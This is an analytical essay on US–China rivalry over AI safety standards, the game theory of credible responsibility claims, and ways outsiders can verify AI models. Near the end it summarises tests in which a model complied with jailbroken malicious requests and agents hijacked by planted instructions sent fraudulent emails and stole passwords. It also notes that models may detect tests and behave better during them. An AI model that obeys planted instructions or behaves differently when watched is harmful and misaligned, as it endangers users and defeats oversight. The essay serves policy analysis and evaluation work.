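Standards work begins with the choice of topic. Alibaba's project went to a vote between October 2024 and January 2025. The proposal form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), makes a fair case that existing standards left a gap, since ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls specific to generative AI. It lists risks such as help with malware or with chemical and biological weapons, invented facts, leaks of personal information, and output that conflicts with "regulations and ethics". An American expert could agree to all of this, but the last item will mean different things under different countries' laws. The project leader works for Alibaba, but the proposer named on the form is the committee's American manager, so the proposal is not simply Chinese.

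National interests can also enter standards through definitions. Chinese leaders use the political term "controllable" in several senses, which the committee may have narrowed. Chinese experts led the work on a 2024 ISO/IEC specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. The committee calls a system controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in it. Engineers can test whether a system meets this definition, and the result does not depend on who governs the country.

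According to ISO, an American, Wael Diab, will chair the committee until the end of 2027, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat. A chair should act neutrally, but still influences the agenda and helps decide whether an objection is still serious enough to hold up a text. Chinese experts lead two of the five working groups, on data and on computational methods. Neither handles trustworthiness, the subject of the group that received Alibaba's project.

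Countries can also try to gain influence by submitting many proposals. The Chinese government pays companies a subsidy for each one they submit to an international body. Sheehan and Feldgoise found that these subsidies produced many poor proposals, which committees reject but have to spend time reading. Some American companies left ITU groups because of this, so a country can weaken a committee without winning any votes.

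### Company-led and state-coordinated systems

ANSI, a private non-profit, represents the United States at ISO. Most American experts work for companies that pay for their time and travel, so they attend when a standard matters to the business. CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, has no seat of its own. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 paper, explains that to take part, such an institute would have to advise its country's official representative or have one of its experts nominated. It argues that the institutes' participation matters because most of the organizations in SC 42 know less about advanced AI than the institutes do.

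A government agency, the Standardization Administration of China, represents China in technical standards committees. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents it at the ITU, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. In 2024, the ministry set targets of at least 50 national and industry-sector AI standards and participation in at least 20 international ones by 2026, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written by a European standards expert posted to China who attended the meeting.

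Targets like these make the totals look more impressive than they are. By December 2025 Chinese planners had identified 344 AI standards to write or maintain. One set of nine documents grades the intelligence of consumer devices, with separate parts for televisions, glasses, loudspeakers and earphones. None of the nine is mainly about safety, but each adds as much to the total as a standard on managing AI risks.

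The two systems differ, but not completely. Huawei and Alibaba employees write many of the Chinese drafts, and officials have tried to give industry a larger role. Washington has meanwhile moved closer to state direction. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, reports that Washington's 2023 strategy promised standards that would express American values and help American companies compete fairly. The paper also points out that counting countries can be misleading. An American company with offices in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could pay for experts in five national delegations.

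### Safety and politics in China's own tests

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese authorities released in September 2025, is a voluntary guide to the risks that laws and standards should address. It divides them into flaws in the technology, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society. Many of these risks would be familiar to American safety researchers, such as models that help people make weapons and systems that escape human control. But the framework also treats threats to national sovereignty and social order as safety risks, so a ministry that adopted the whole list would adopt those as well.

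The AI Safety Benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, also mixes political questions with others and scores models on several dimensions. The political questions that Wong and Fedasiuk criticize come under "content safety" and extend to major national policies. A foreign buyer who sees only an overall score cannot tell whether a model did well because it protects personal data or because it avoids discussing Taiwan. Scores for each category would solve much of the problem, since the buyer could ignore the political part.

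Safety is harder to separate from politics in China's national standards for large models, the first three of which came out in December 2025. One of them specifies how to test and evaluate a model. Officials designed the series to support China's binding rules on generative AI. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) explains that these rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A laboratory that certifies that a model meets Chinese legal requirements is therefore vouching for the model's politics as well as its safety. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two parts of the series.

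American rules contain political tests too. Trump's order on "woke AI" requires the federal government to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama regard the order's opening as culture-war rhetoric but its demands as modest, because suppliers can largely comply by disclosing how they built and evaluated a model. A company that refuses loses federal customers, while one that refuses the Chinese rules cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public.

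### Stricter, vaguer or duplicated

The clearest effect of national interests so far is duplicate standards. Alibaba's experts are writing a Chinese standard on generative AI risks at the same time as the international one, whose framework they have borrowed. At the December 2025 meeting, one of them said that the international specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China, so the Chinese version would differ substantially. Many others there wanted to publish the Chinese standard before ISO finished, to gain what SESEC calls a "first-mover advantage". An earlier Chinese standard, on assessing how well companies manage AI risk, also drew on an ISO/IEC text but added its own system of grades.

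If the US and China adopt different standards, a developer selling in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. If each assessment took a team six weeks and two thirds of the questions were the same, a shared standard would save four of the twelve weeks. Answering the same questions twice adds nothing to safety, but one country's extra questions might improve it by catching a fault that the other's miss.

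Europe also duplicates work, for reasons that have little to do with China. European committees began writing a separate standard for the quality management that the AI Act requires, because the act is meant to protect people, while ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organization's own objectives. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have done some of the work needed to meet the European standard, but it cannot assume that it complies with the law. The European standard should be the stricter of the two, because a law specified what it had to protect.

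The committees missed the April 2025 deadline for the European standards, which helped cause the delay to the act itself. Developing a European standard takes six years on average. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting this to four and clarifying when it could use "common specifications", a substitute for unfinished standards (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). A faster process would give small firms and consumer groups less of the time they need to read drafts. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organizations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

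ISO/IEC 42001 is vague mainly because it has to suit a bank, a hospital and a chatbot company, and because ISO uses the same outline for all its management standards. Rivalry may have made experts more willing to settle for general wording, but the published record doesn't show whether it did. The record also contains no good example of an international AI standard that became stricter because the United States and China were competing to look responsible. Governments can gain credit just by taking part. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, includes voting membership of SC 42 and the publication of national AI standards among its criteria, and a country can meet both without requiring anything of developers.

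### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were shaping proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance technology. This case alarmed Western critics more than any other, and human rights advocates objected that the drafts went beyond technical specifications by recommending uses for the technology. *Geopolitics of digital standards*, a 2021 study of China's role, includes the facial recognition proposal among its five case studies.

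Such a standard can matter even though it is voluntary, because poorer countries often rely on ITU texts when they lack the resources to write their own. If a standard specified that a camera system should record each person's apparent ethnicity, and a city copied the standard into its tender, every bidder would have to offer that function, even if the city council had never debated whether it wanted it. A supplier that already sold such a system would have an advantage over competitors that had to build one.

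### How much influence China has

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that China is exporting its model of AI governance and that democracies must act soon. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of Chinese standards to make exporting easier for Chinese companies and costlier for American ones. Both articles are persuasive about censorship inside China but offer much less evidence that an international committee has adopted it.

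China's presence has certainly grown. The figures below come from the United States Studies Centre.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | China's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership posts in ISO committees | 21 in 1998 | 373 in 2023 | Third |
| ISO committees in which China has a vote | 465 in 2005 | 763 in 2024 | Ahead of all the major Western powers |
| IEC committee secretariats | 6 in 2012 | 15 in 2024 | Sixth |
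| Chinese companies' share of ITU contributions on telecoms | 4% in 2002 | 55% in 2021 | More than everyone else combined |

Members of the OECD still held 84% of the ISO leadership posts in 2023. A comparison of these posts with patents and scientific articles found that China had fewer than its research output would suggest, while European countries had more. On that evidence, China's share of leadership posts is catching up with its weight in technology. The ITU is the exception, and participants also complain most about weak procedures there.

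The number of seats a country holds on a committee does not show whether its participants broke the rules. Sheehan and Feldgoise read 15 submissions that American organizations, mostly industry associations, made to a NIST inquiry in 2021. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said that the problem existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that companies may have kept quiet because they feared retaliation in China or an overreaction from Washington. They also cite a report that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings received orders, in violation of the rules, to vote for Huawei's proposal. *Will China Set Global Tech Standards?*, from Georgetown University's CSET, treats the coordinated Chinese effort on 5G mobile networks as an exception, because Chinese companies had a technical lead there and a phone that doesn't follow the standard won't connect.

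Most of this research covers technical standards in general and predates the recent surge in AI work. ISO does not routinely publish votes, so outsiders cannot check the research against them. Within SC 42, more than 100 of over 800 experts are Chinese. The best evidence on AI may be what Alibaba's expert said about the generative AI project. If Chinese participants had written their government's requirements into the international text, they would have had little need to change it substantially for use in China.

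Sheehan and Feldgoise's main reassurance is that companies can ignore a bad standard. This is true of voluntary standards, but becomes less so each time a legislature or purchasing office refers to one. A large American developer can decline to use an ITU text on facial recognition, but a small supplier bidding for a contract that requires it cannot. Excluding Chinese experts would not remove that risk, and Sheehan and Feldgoise think it would probably destroy the international system. They recommend collecting better data on attempted manipulation and helping more American experts take part. An easier precaution for a government that buys AI is to read the test questions before writing a standard into a contract.

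## When a claim of responsibility is believable

Unlike a government that can read the test questions for an AI model, most customers and rivals have to judge foreign AI largely by what its makers choose to say and do. Economists and political scientists have studied when such statements and actions should change an outsider's mind, mostly using the examples of job applicants and states that threaten each other with war.

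### What talk can do

Cheap talk affects the speaker only through how the listener reacts, but it can still be informative. In an example from Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996), an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and does not know the ability of an applicant, Sally. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she will tell the truth, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will say the same thing either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

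Suppose American engineers find a flaw in an open-weight model that hospitals in both countries use, and they warn Beijing. They have little reason to invent the flaw, so the warning is believable without further proof. But suppose American software disables part of China's power grid, and Washington says over the planned alert channel that the program escaped its control. This might be true, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Kratsios's "gold standard" claim has a similar weakness. He would want foreign buyers to believe it whether or not American models were safe, just as a Chinese diplomat would want them to believe the same about Chinese models.

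*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzed cases between these extremes, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. It found that the speaker can credibly reveal only the range in which the truth lies, and that talk can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

In a simple version, a model's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Its developer wants a hospital to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is, but no higher, because a hospital that trusted the model too much would have accidents. An exact score would be useless, since the developer would inflate it and the hospital would discount it. But the developer can credibly say whether the score is above or below 30. The hospital treats "below 30" as a score of 15 and "above 30" as 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose score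 is exactly 30 would like the hospital to believe 40, which is halfway between the two. Developers with lower scores therefore prefer to say "below 30", and those with higher scores prefer "above 30". If developers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the hospital could learn nothing from their claims.

Summit declarations may be vague because governments whose interests partly conflict cannot make more precise claims that others would believe. Vague language is therefore not necessarily a sign of bad faith.

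### How far an observer should change their mind

How much an observer can learn from a claim depends on who else would have made it. Suppose a foreign ministry thinks there is a 40% chance that a supplier's government is strict, meaning it enforces demanding AI requirements. Out of 100 such governments, 40 would be strict and 60 lax. If 95% of the strict ones and 90% of the lax ones claim to be responsible, the ministry will hear the claim from 38 strict governments and 54 lax ones. After hearing a government make the claim, the ministry should raise its estimate of the chance that the government is strict only to 38/92, or about 41%.

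Now suppose that 80% of strict governments would accept outside inspection, but only 10% of lax ones would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that a government which accepts is strict:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.38 ≈ 84%

| What the government does | Strict governments, out of 40 | Lax governments, out of 60 | Chance that it is strict |
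| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims to be responsible | 38 | 54 | 41% |
| Makes no such claim | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Accepts outside inspection | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| Refuses outside inspection | 8 | 54 | 13% |

A government gains almost nothing by claiming to be responsible, but staying silent would lower the ministry's belief that it is responsible from 40% to 25%. This helps explain why nearly every government with an AI industry makes the claim.

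The 84% reflects only the government's willingness to be inspected, before any inspection takes place. Strict governments may also have good reasons to refuse. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Brundage points out that the information needed to show that AI is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. If only 30% of strict governments accepted inspection because of such concerns, acceptance would raise the ministry's belief to 67%. Refusal would be only weak evidence of laxity, lowering the ministry's belief to 34%.

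### Signals that only some can afford

Lax governments will refuse inspection more often than strict ones if they have more to lose from it. Spence made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Education costs the less productive workers twice as much, in money and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who completes a course and 1 to everyone else. If the course costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the others 0.75, the extra pay of 1 is worth it only for the more productive workers. The employer can then identify them by their education, even if the course taught them nothing useful. If the course cost everyone the same, the employer could not use it to tell them apart.

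The same reasoning gives a condition for believing a state. A signal separates strict states from lax ones when

cost to a strict state < benefit of being believed < cost to a lax state.

Suppose a strict state loses 4 units by accepting inspection, mostly in staff time and secrecy. A lax state loses 15, because it must also repair its faults or let inspectors expose them. If being believed is worth 10, accepting gives the strict state a net gain of 6 but would give the lax one a net loss of 5, so only the strict state accepts. If being believed is worth 20, the net gains are 16 and 5, so both accept, and an observer who saw a 40% chance that the state was strict still sees a 40% chance. If being believed is worth only 3, neither accepts.

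A more valuable reputation therefore needs a costlier signal. With a benefit of 20, an inspection 50% more demanding would cost the two states 6 and 22.5, so again only the state with the lower cost would gain from accepting it. Likewise, an assurance that was convincing when a country exported little AI may not be convincing when its exports are worth a hundred times as much.

A signal can also lose its value if it becomes easier to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the questions of how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show, and how perverse incentives may change the signal's meaning over time. If consultants learned to get a lax state through the original inspection for 8 units instead of 15, a benefit of 10 would make passing worthwhile for both states, and observers could no longer use the inspection to tell them apart.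 Observers who remembered the early inspections might still trust the later ones.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that leaders can send. They can tie their own hands by making a public commitment that their voters will punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by spending money upfront, for example on moving troops, regardless of what happens later. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the model's logic for ruling out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

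In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more mechanisms by asking when a state incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, applies all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | AI example in the brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
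| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models |

These examples do not automatically meet the separating condition. A public commitment to test models constrains a government only if someone would penalize it for breaking the commitment, and rhetorical entrapment depends on the same threat. A testing laboratory costs about the same for any government to build, and a lax government could build one and ignore its results. Interpretable models may be a better signal, because a developer recovers the expense mainly by studying how its models work internally and using what it finds.

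Brundage suggests rewarding people anywhere in the world who report false claims about AI, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who report financial fraud. This could turn an empty claim into a credible commitment by making a lie more likely to be exposed. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from lying but lose 50 if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss is 5, so lying is worthwhile. If rewards raised the chance to 30%, the expected loss would rise to 15, and lying would no longer be worthwhile.

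Audiences do not always respond to costly signals as the theory predicts. In Quek's experiments, tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. An earlier paper, *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016), found that more resolved participants were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents did not back down as those participants expected. These experiments were about standing firm in a dispute, so they are only indirect evidence on AI safety, but a government could likewise spend heavily on a signal that its audience ignores.

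### Why promises are harder to believe than threats

Much of this theory concerns states that want to look willing to fight. A state that claims to be responsible is trying to reassure others, which is usually harder, according to *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026).

Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they are less likely to punish one who breaks a promise to a rival. If an American president promised Beijing to hold back a powerful model and then released it, many voters might approve. Restraint is also risky for honest states, because a country that delays a military AI system may become more vulnerable to third parties, even if it never meant to attack anyone. Honest states may therefore send only weak signals of restraint, which dishonest states can easily copy.

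Changes in power make current behavior a poor guide to future behavior. Yoder notes that in the early 2000s China had shown no significant sign of wanting to overturn the international order. But American observers knew that even a hostile China would have good reason to cooperate while it grew stronger, so its cooperation did little to reassure them.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Foreign governments might attack first if they thought such AI would soon let the United States dominate them. Patell and Guest think sunk costs would work badly as a signal, because an aggressive United States would gain even more than a restrained one from being left alone until it was strong enough, and so would accept the same costs. The separating condition above assumes that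 both kinds of state gain equally from being believed, so the signal has to be costlier when the dishonest one gains more.

They find reducible costs more promising. For instance, the United States could place assets in escrow that it would get back only if it kept its promise. But there is little precedent for this, and the assets might have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination. Full reassurance may not be necessary, however. A rival that already doubts that AI could bring such dominance, or that the United States would use AI to dominate, may need only a little more confidence to decide against war.

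### Whose promise, and to whom?

Signalling models usually treat a state as one actor with fixed intentions, an assumption that fits AI poorly. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Someone with this view could take an American company's caution as evidence of the government's intentions. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how misleading that could be, because the Pentagon rejected the limits the company had insisted on.

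Governments also change. Brundage noted before the 2024 election that Trump intended to reverse Biden's order on AI, so even an observer certain of the Biden administration's sincerity had reason to discount its claims. Suppose the observer is 84% sure that the present government is strict, but there is an even chance that another will replace it next year, and the observer gives an unknown successor only a 40% chance of being strict. The chance of a strict government next year is then 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 40%, or 62%. A law that is hard to repeal would warrant a smaller discount than an order that the next president can revoke on taking office.

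Whether a claim is believable also depends on who else hears it. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest. Suppose a developer would gain 3 units by exaggerating its safety testing to customers, but would lose 5 if its own engineers believed the exaggeration and became careless. If it could speak to each group privately, it would mislead the customers and tell the engineers the truth. In a public statement, it would lose 2 units overall by lying, so it would be honest with both. But if it would gain 8 units from misleading customers, it would lie in public, and its engineers could no longer rely on its public statements.

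Speakers can avoid this discipline by giving each audience something to quote, as Kratsios did in New Delhi, or by making different promises in private. Nossel, in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, argues that Anthropic implicitly acknowledged two versions of Claude, one with firm ethical constraints and another that would do almost anything the Pentagon asked. CSET warns that American promotion of "democratic AI" could lead to charges of hypocrisy and a break with partners who do not share its principles. An Emirati partner and a human rights group will probably want different things from the same promise.

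### Anthropic's delay in 2022

Anthropic's decision not to release an early version of Claude in 2022 shows how hard it can be to interpret a costly act. The company had the model before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. NDTV quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic was worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He also said that the company lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. CSET's brief treated the delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic would go on losing business that it could not later recover.

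Anthropic's delay seems to meet part of the separating condition. A company that cared only about profit would have lost sales and gained little in return, while one that feared a race would have lost the same sales but gained some of the time it wanted. Few people knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic may have given up much more than it meant to. An observer should therefore judge its intentions by the cost it expected at the time.

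A company might also hold back a model because it is unreliable or too expensive to run for millions of users. Suppose an observer in 2022 gave a 40% chance that Anthropic was unusually careful, and thought that half of careful companies would delay in its position. If only 5% of ordinary companies would delay, the observer should raise that estimate to 87% after seeing the delay. If 20% would delay for commercial or technical reasons, the estimate should rise only to about 63%. To choose between these figures, outsiders would need to know how well the model worked and what it cost to run, but they mainly have Amodei's account of the company's motives. Anthropic could have sent a clearer signal by publishing in advance the conditions under which it would delay a model and agreeing to pay a penalty if it broke them.

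In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and offered it to only about forty companies because of its ability to find security holes, according to a commentator's blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic's motives were again open to question because, although it gave up public sales, calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. An unauthorized group gained access through a contractor on the day of the announcement. Even if Anthropic's caution was sincere, its willingness to limit access did not show that it could keep intruders out.

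## What outsiders can check

Even a sincere company can fail to keep its promises, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A foreign buyer therefore also needs verification, meaning evidence about the AI that does not depend on trusting its maker. How much evidence the buyer can get depends on what the claim is about.

A developer or government that calls its AI safe may mean that a model behaves well, that an online service has good safeguards, that the developer trained the model carefully, or that the state enforces its laws. An outsider who runs the model on a rented server can learn a lot about how it behaves but almost nothing about how the developer trained it.

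| Subject of the claim | What someone must observe | Who can check | Access they need | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model's behavior | Answers to many test requests | Any competent laboratory | The model's file, or a paid account | Whatever nobody thought to ask |
| Safeguards on a service | Filters, account bans, monitoring of users | Customers in part, invited testers more fully | An account, or the company's internal records | How often safeguards fail in real use |
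| Training | Data, computing use, earlier versions of the model | The developer, and sometimes an auditor or regulator | Confidential files and staff | Anything the developer left out of its files |
| Enforcement of a law | Inspections, penalties, changes that companies made | Courts, journalists, legislators | Published cases and official records | Breaches that officials ignored or settled quietly |

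Official statistics on enforcement can be hard to use. In June 2025 China's internet regulator said that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. A foreign reader cannot tell from that total how many other products broke the rules and stayed on sale.

China requires companies to label AI-generated images, and a researcher could check compliance by making an image in each of 50 Chinese apps and counting the visible labels. If ten apps left the label off, repeating the test six months later would help show whether the rule was being enforced. The main obstacle would be that many Chinese apps ask for a Chinese phone number.

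Outsiders also can't fully check compliance with American rules. Anyone can see whether a developer has published the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires, but only insiders know whether its staff follow the plan. The law therefore protects employees who report serious dangers.

### What a test can show

To test a model's behavior, a laboratory decides what would count as a failure, collects requests that might cause one, sends them to the model under fixed settings and grades the answers. It then does the same with a comparison model. Choices at each step can change the result. A model that refuses a plain request for attack code may comply when the tester rewords it, or may write much better code with more time and software tools, so a tester who gives up early can make a dangerous model look safe.

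A model can pass every test and still fail many times in use. If it handles 300 randomly chosen requests without failing, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. On a service that receives a million such requests a day, a failure rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 failures daily.

Models may also detect a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to do this during emissions tests, but a model might learn to do it without anyone intending it. A failed test is still good evidence of a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence that there is none, particularly for a capable model, because the tester has seen only how the model behaves when it may have detected the test. More realistic tests and records of everyday use help, but neither rules the problem out.

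### Open-weight and closed models

A foreign laboratory can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's knowledge or cooperation. It can examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it to see how easily a criminal could remove its safeguards, and repeat the same tests on the same file a year later. A country that trusts neither the United States nor China can therefore check open-weight models much more easily than closed ones.

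But the file does not contain the training data or the results of the developer's own tests, and outsiders can learn little from it about how other people use the model. A bank might put a strict filter in front of the model, while another company might remove its refusals and sell the result under a new name. The original developer may not know about either.

An outside laboratory testing a closed model sends requests through an account and sees only the answers. The developer can change the model between tests, and could recognise the tester's account and treat it differently. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Yet the developer has records of what its customers do with the model, which nobody has for an open model that anyone can copy. If the company let someone trustworthy examine those records, outsiders could learn more about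 the model's real use than they could about an open model's.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. Outsiders will therefore tend to find and publish more faults in Chinese models, even if the two countries' models are equally safe.

### Audits with confidential access

An auditor can check a developer's claims against evidence the public can't see. The developer and the auditor first agree on which claims to check, such as a claim that no model goes on sale before it has passed certain tests. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, reads internal documents, interviews staff and may test a version of the model without its usual filters. It then publishes its conclusion but leaves out the trade secrets. The public has to trust the auditor, so it matters a great deal who pays it, who chose the questions and whether the company can block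 the report.

Some outside checking already happens. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results. Anthropic also let METR, a non-profit evaluation group in California, review its confidential assessment of whether a model might sabotage the company's work. Both companies took part voluntarily.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Audits today are at the lower end, which may satisfy a customer but would not satisfy a rival government. The outside auditors that six American technology companies promised Trump in September 2026 could improve auditing practice if their contracts allow them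 to publish unfavorable findings.

The European Commission has stronger legal powers than any private auditor. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and ask for access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese developers that offer such models in the EU. Regulators outside the EU, such as one in Nairobi, would still see only what the Commission chose to publish.

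### Joint testing by national institutes

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. China is not a member. The members agree on a set of tasks, translate them, run them on the same model and compare their results. For example, a laboratory in Singapore may notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Malay.

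The network's first exercise, in November 2024, tested an open-weight model from Meta for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. It showed that small differences in method could change the results. It was useful to learn this among friendly governments, because a rival would probably have mistaken the same discrepancy for cheating.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to NIST, it has since published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI. Shared methods make it easier for one country to repeat another's test.

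Chinese and American researchers have cooperated more than their governments have. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes twelve rounds of talks between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants produced a glossary with American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. A separate group of scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval. Two laboratories could test for that behavior if they first agreed on what counts as copying.

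Li also explains why joint results may not be widely accepted. A Chinese research network launched in 2025 includes two agencies with direct government ties, so Western scientists cannot easily tell independent analysis from official messaging. Many Chinese scientists would have the same doubt about CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department.

### Records of computing use

Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, which leaves traces in equipment orders, electricity bills and data-centre logs. Inspectors could use them to check whether a developer had trained something larger than it declared. A common approximation is

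training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data,

where a token is a word or part of a word.

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company also reported 2.79 million hours of chip time, or about 10¹⁰ seconds. Each chip would have averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of its rated speed in a standard number format. That rate is realistic, so the reported figures are consistent with each other.

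DeepSeek's figures could agree with each other and still be wrong. An outsider can read the number of parameters from the published file, but has to rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens and GPU hours. A company that had trained for twice as long could halve both of those figures and they would still agree. DeepSeek itself said that its total left out earlier research and experiments.

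Independent logs would let outsiders check part of what a developer declares about its training. If a cloud company rented out the chips, its bills would show how long they ran, and a regulator could compare the bills with the declaration. Developers that own their data centres have no such outside record. Inspectors would also have to find every large site, and a government that wanted to cheat would leave one undeclared. Even complete records would show only the scale of the training, since careful and careless developers can use the same number of chips.

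### Cryptographic and hardware-based proofs

Outsiders can check some claims about software without trusting anyone's records. A standard function turns a model's file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one number in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If a laboratory publishes the hash of the model it tested, a hospital can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare the two. This takes little effort and already works for open-weight models.

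Customers of a closed service never see the model file, so they have to rely on evidence from the hardware that runs it. Some chips can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's device checks the signature before it sends any data. Apple has used a version of this since 2024 for AI requests that iPhones pass to its servers. This method is less convincing between rival states, because a Chinese inspector would have to trust a key from an American chip company, and an American inspector might have to trust one from Huawei.

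A zero-knowledge proof removes some of that dependence. It proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing anything else about the model. Producing one is slow, however. In 2024 researchers needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. This may be fast enough for an occasional spot check, but not for every answer a popular chatbot gives.

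Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. Under one proposal, chips would record hashes of the unfinished model at intervals, and inspectors would later repeat the training for some of those intervals. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 100 of them. Inspectors who repeat 20 randomly chosen segments have an 88% chance of picking at least one false one, using 2% of the original computing. But they would need the training data for those segments, and nobody has yet set up a place where an American company would let Chinese inspectors use it.

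*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If one method failed, the others might still detect cheating. According to the paper, engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, so a treaty signed now would have to depend mostly on the methods that rely on people.

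### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American models (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated office, the diverted agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

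The results on planted instructions matter more to most buyers than the results on refusals. A company that uses DeepSeek's model to sort its email could lose its passwords to a planted instruction even if nobody at the company did anything wrong. Refusals protect other people from a malicious user, and a skilled user can retrain any open-weight model, including an American one, to stop refusing.

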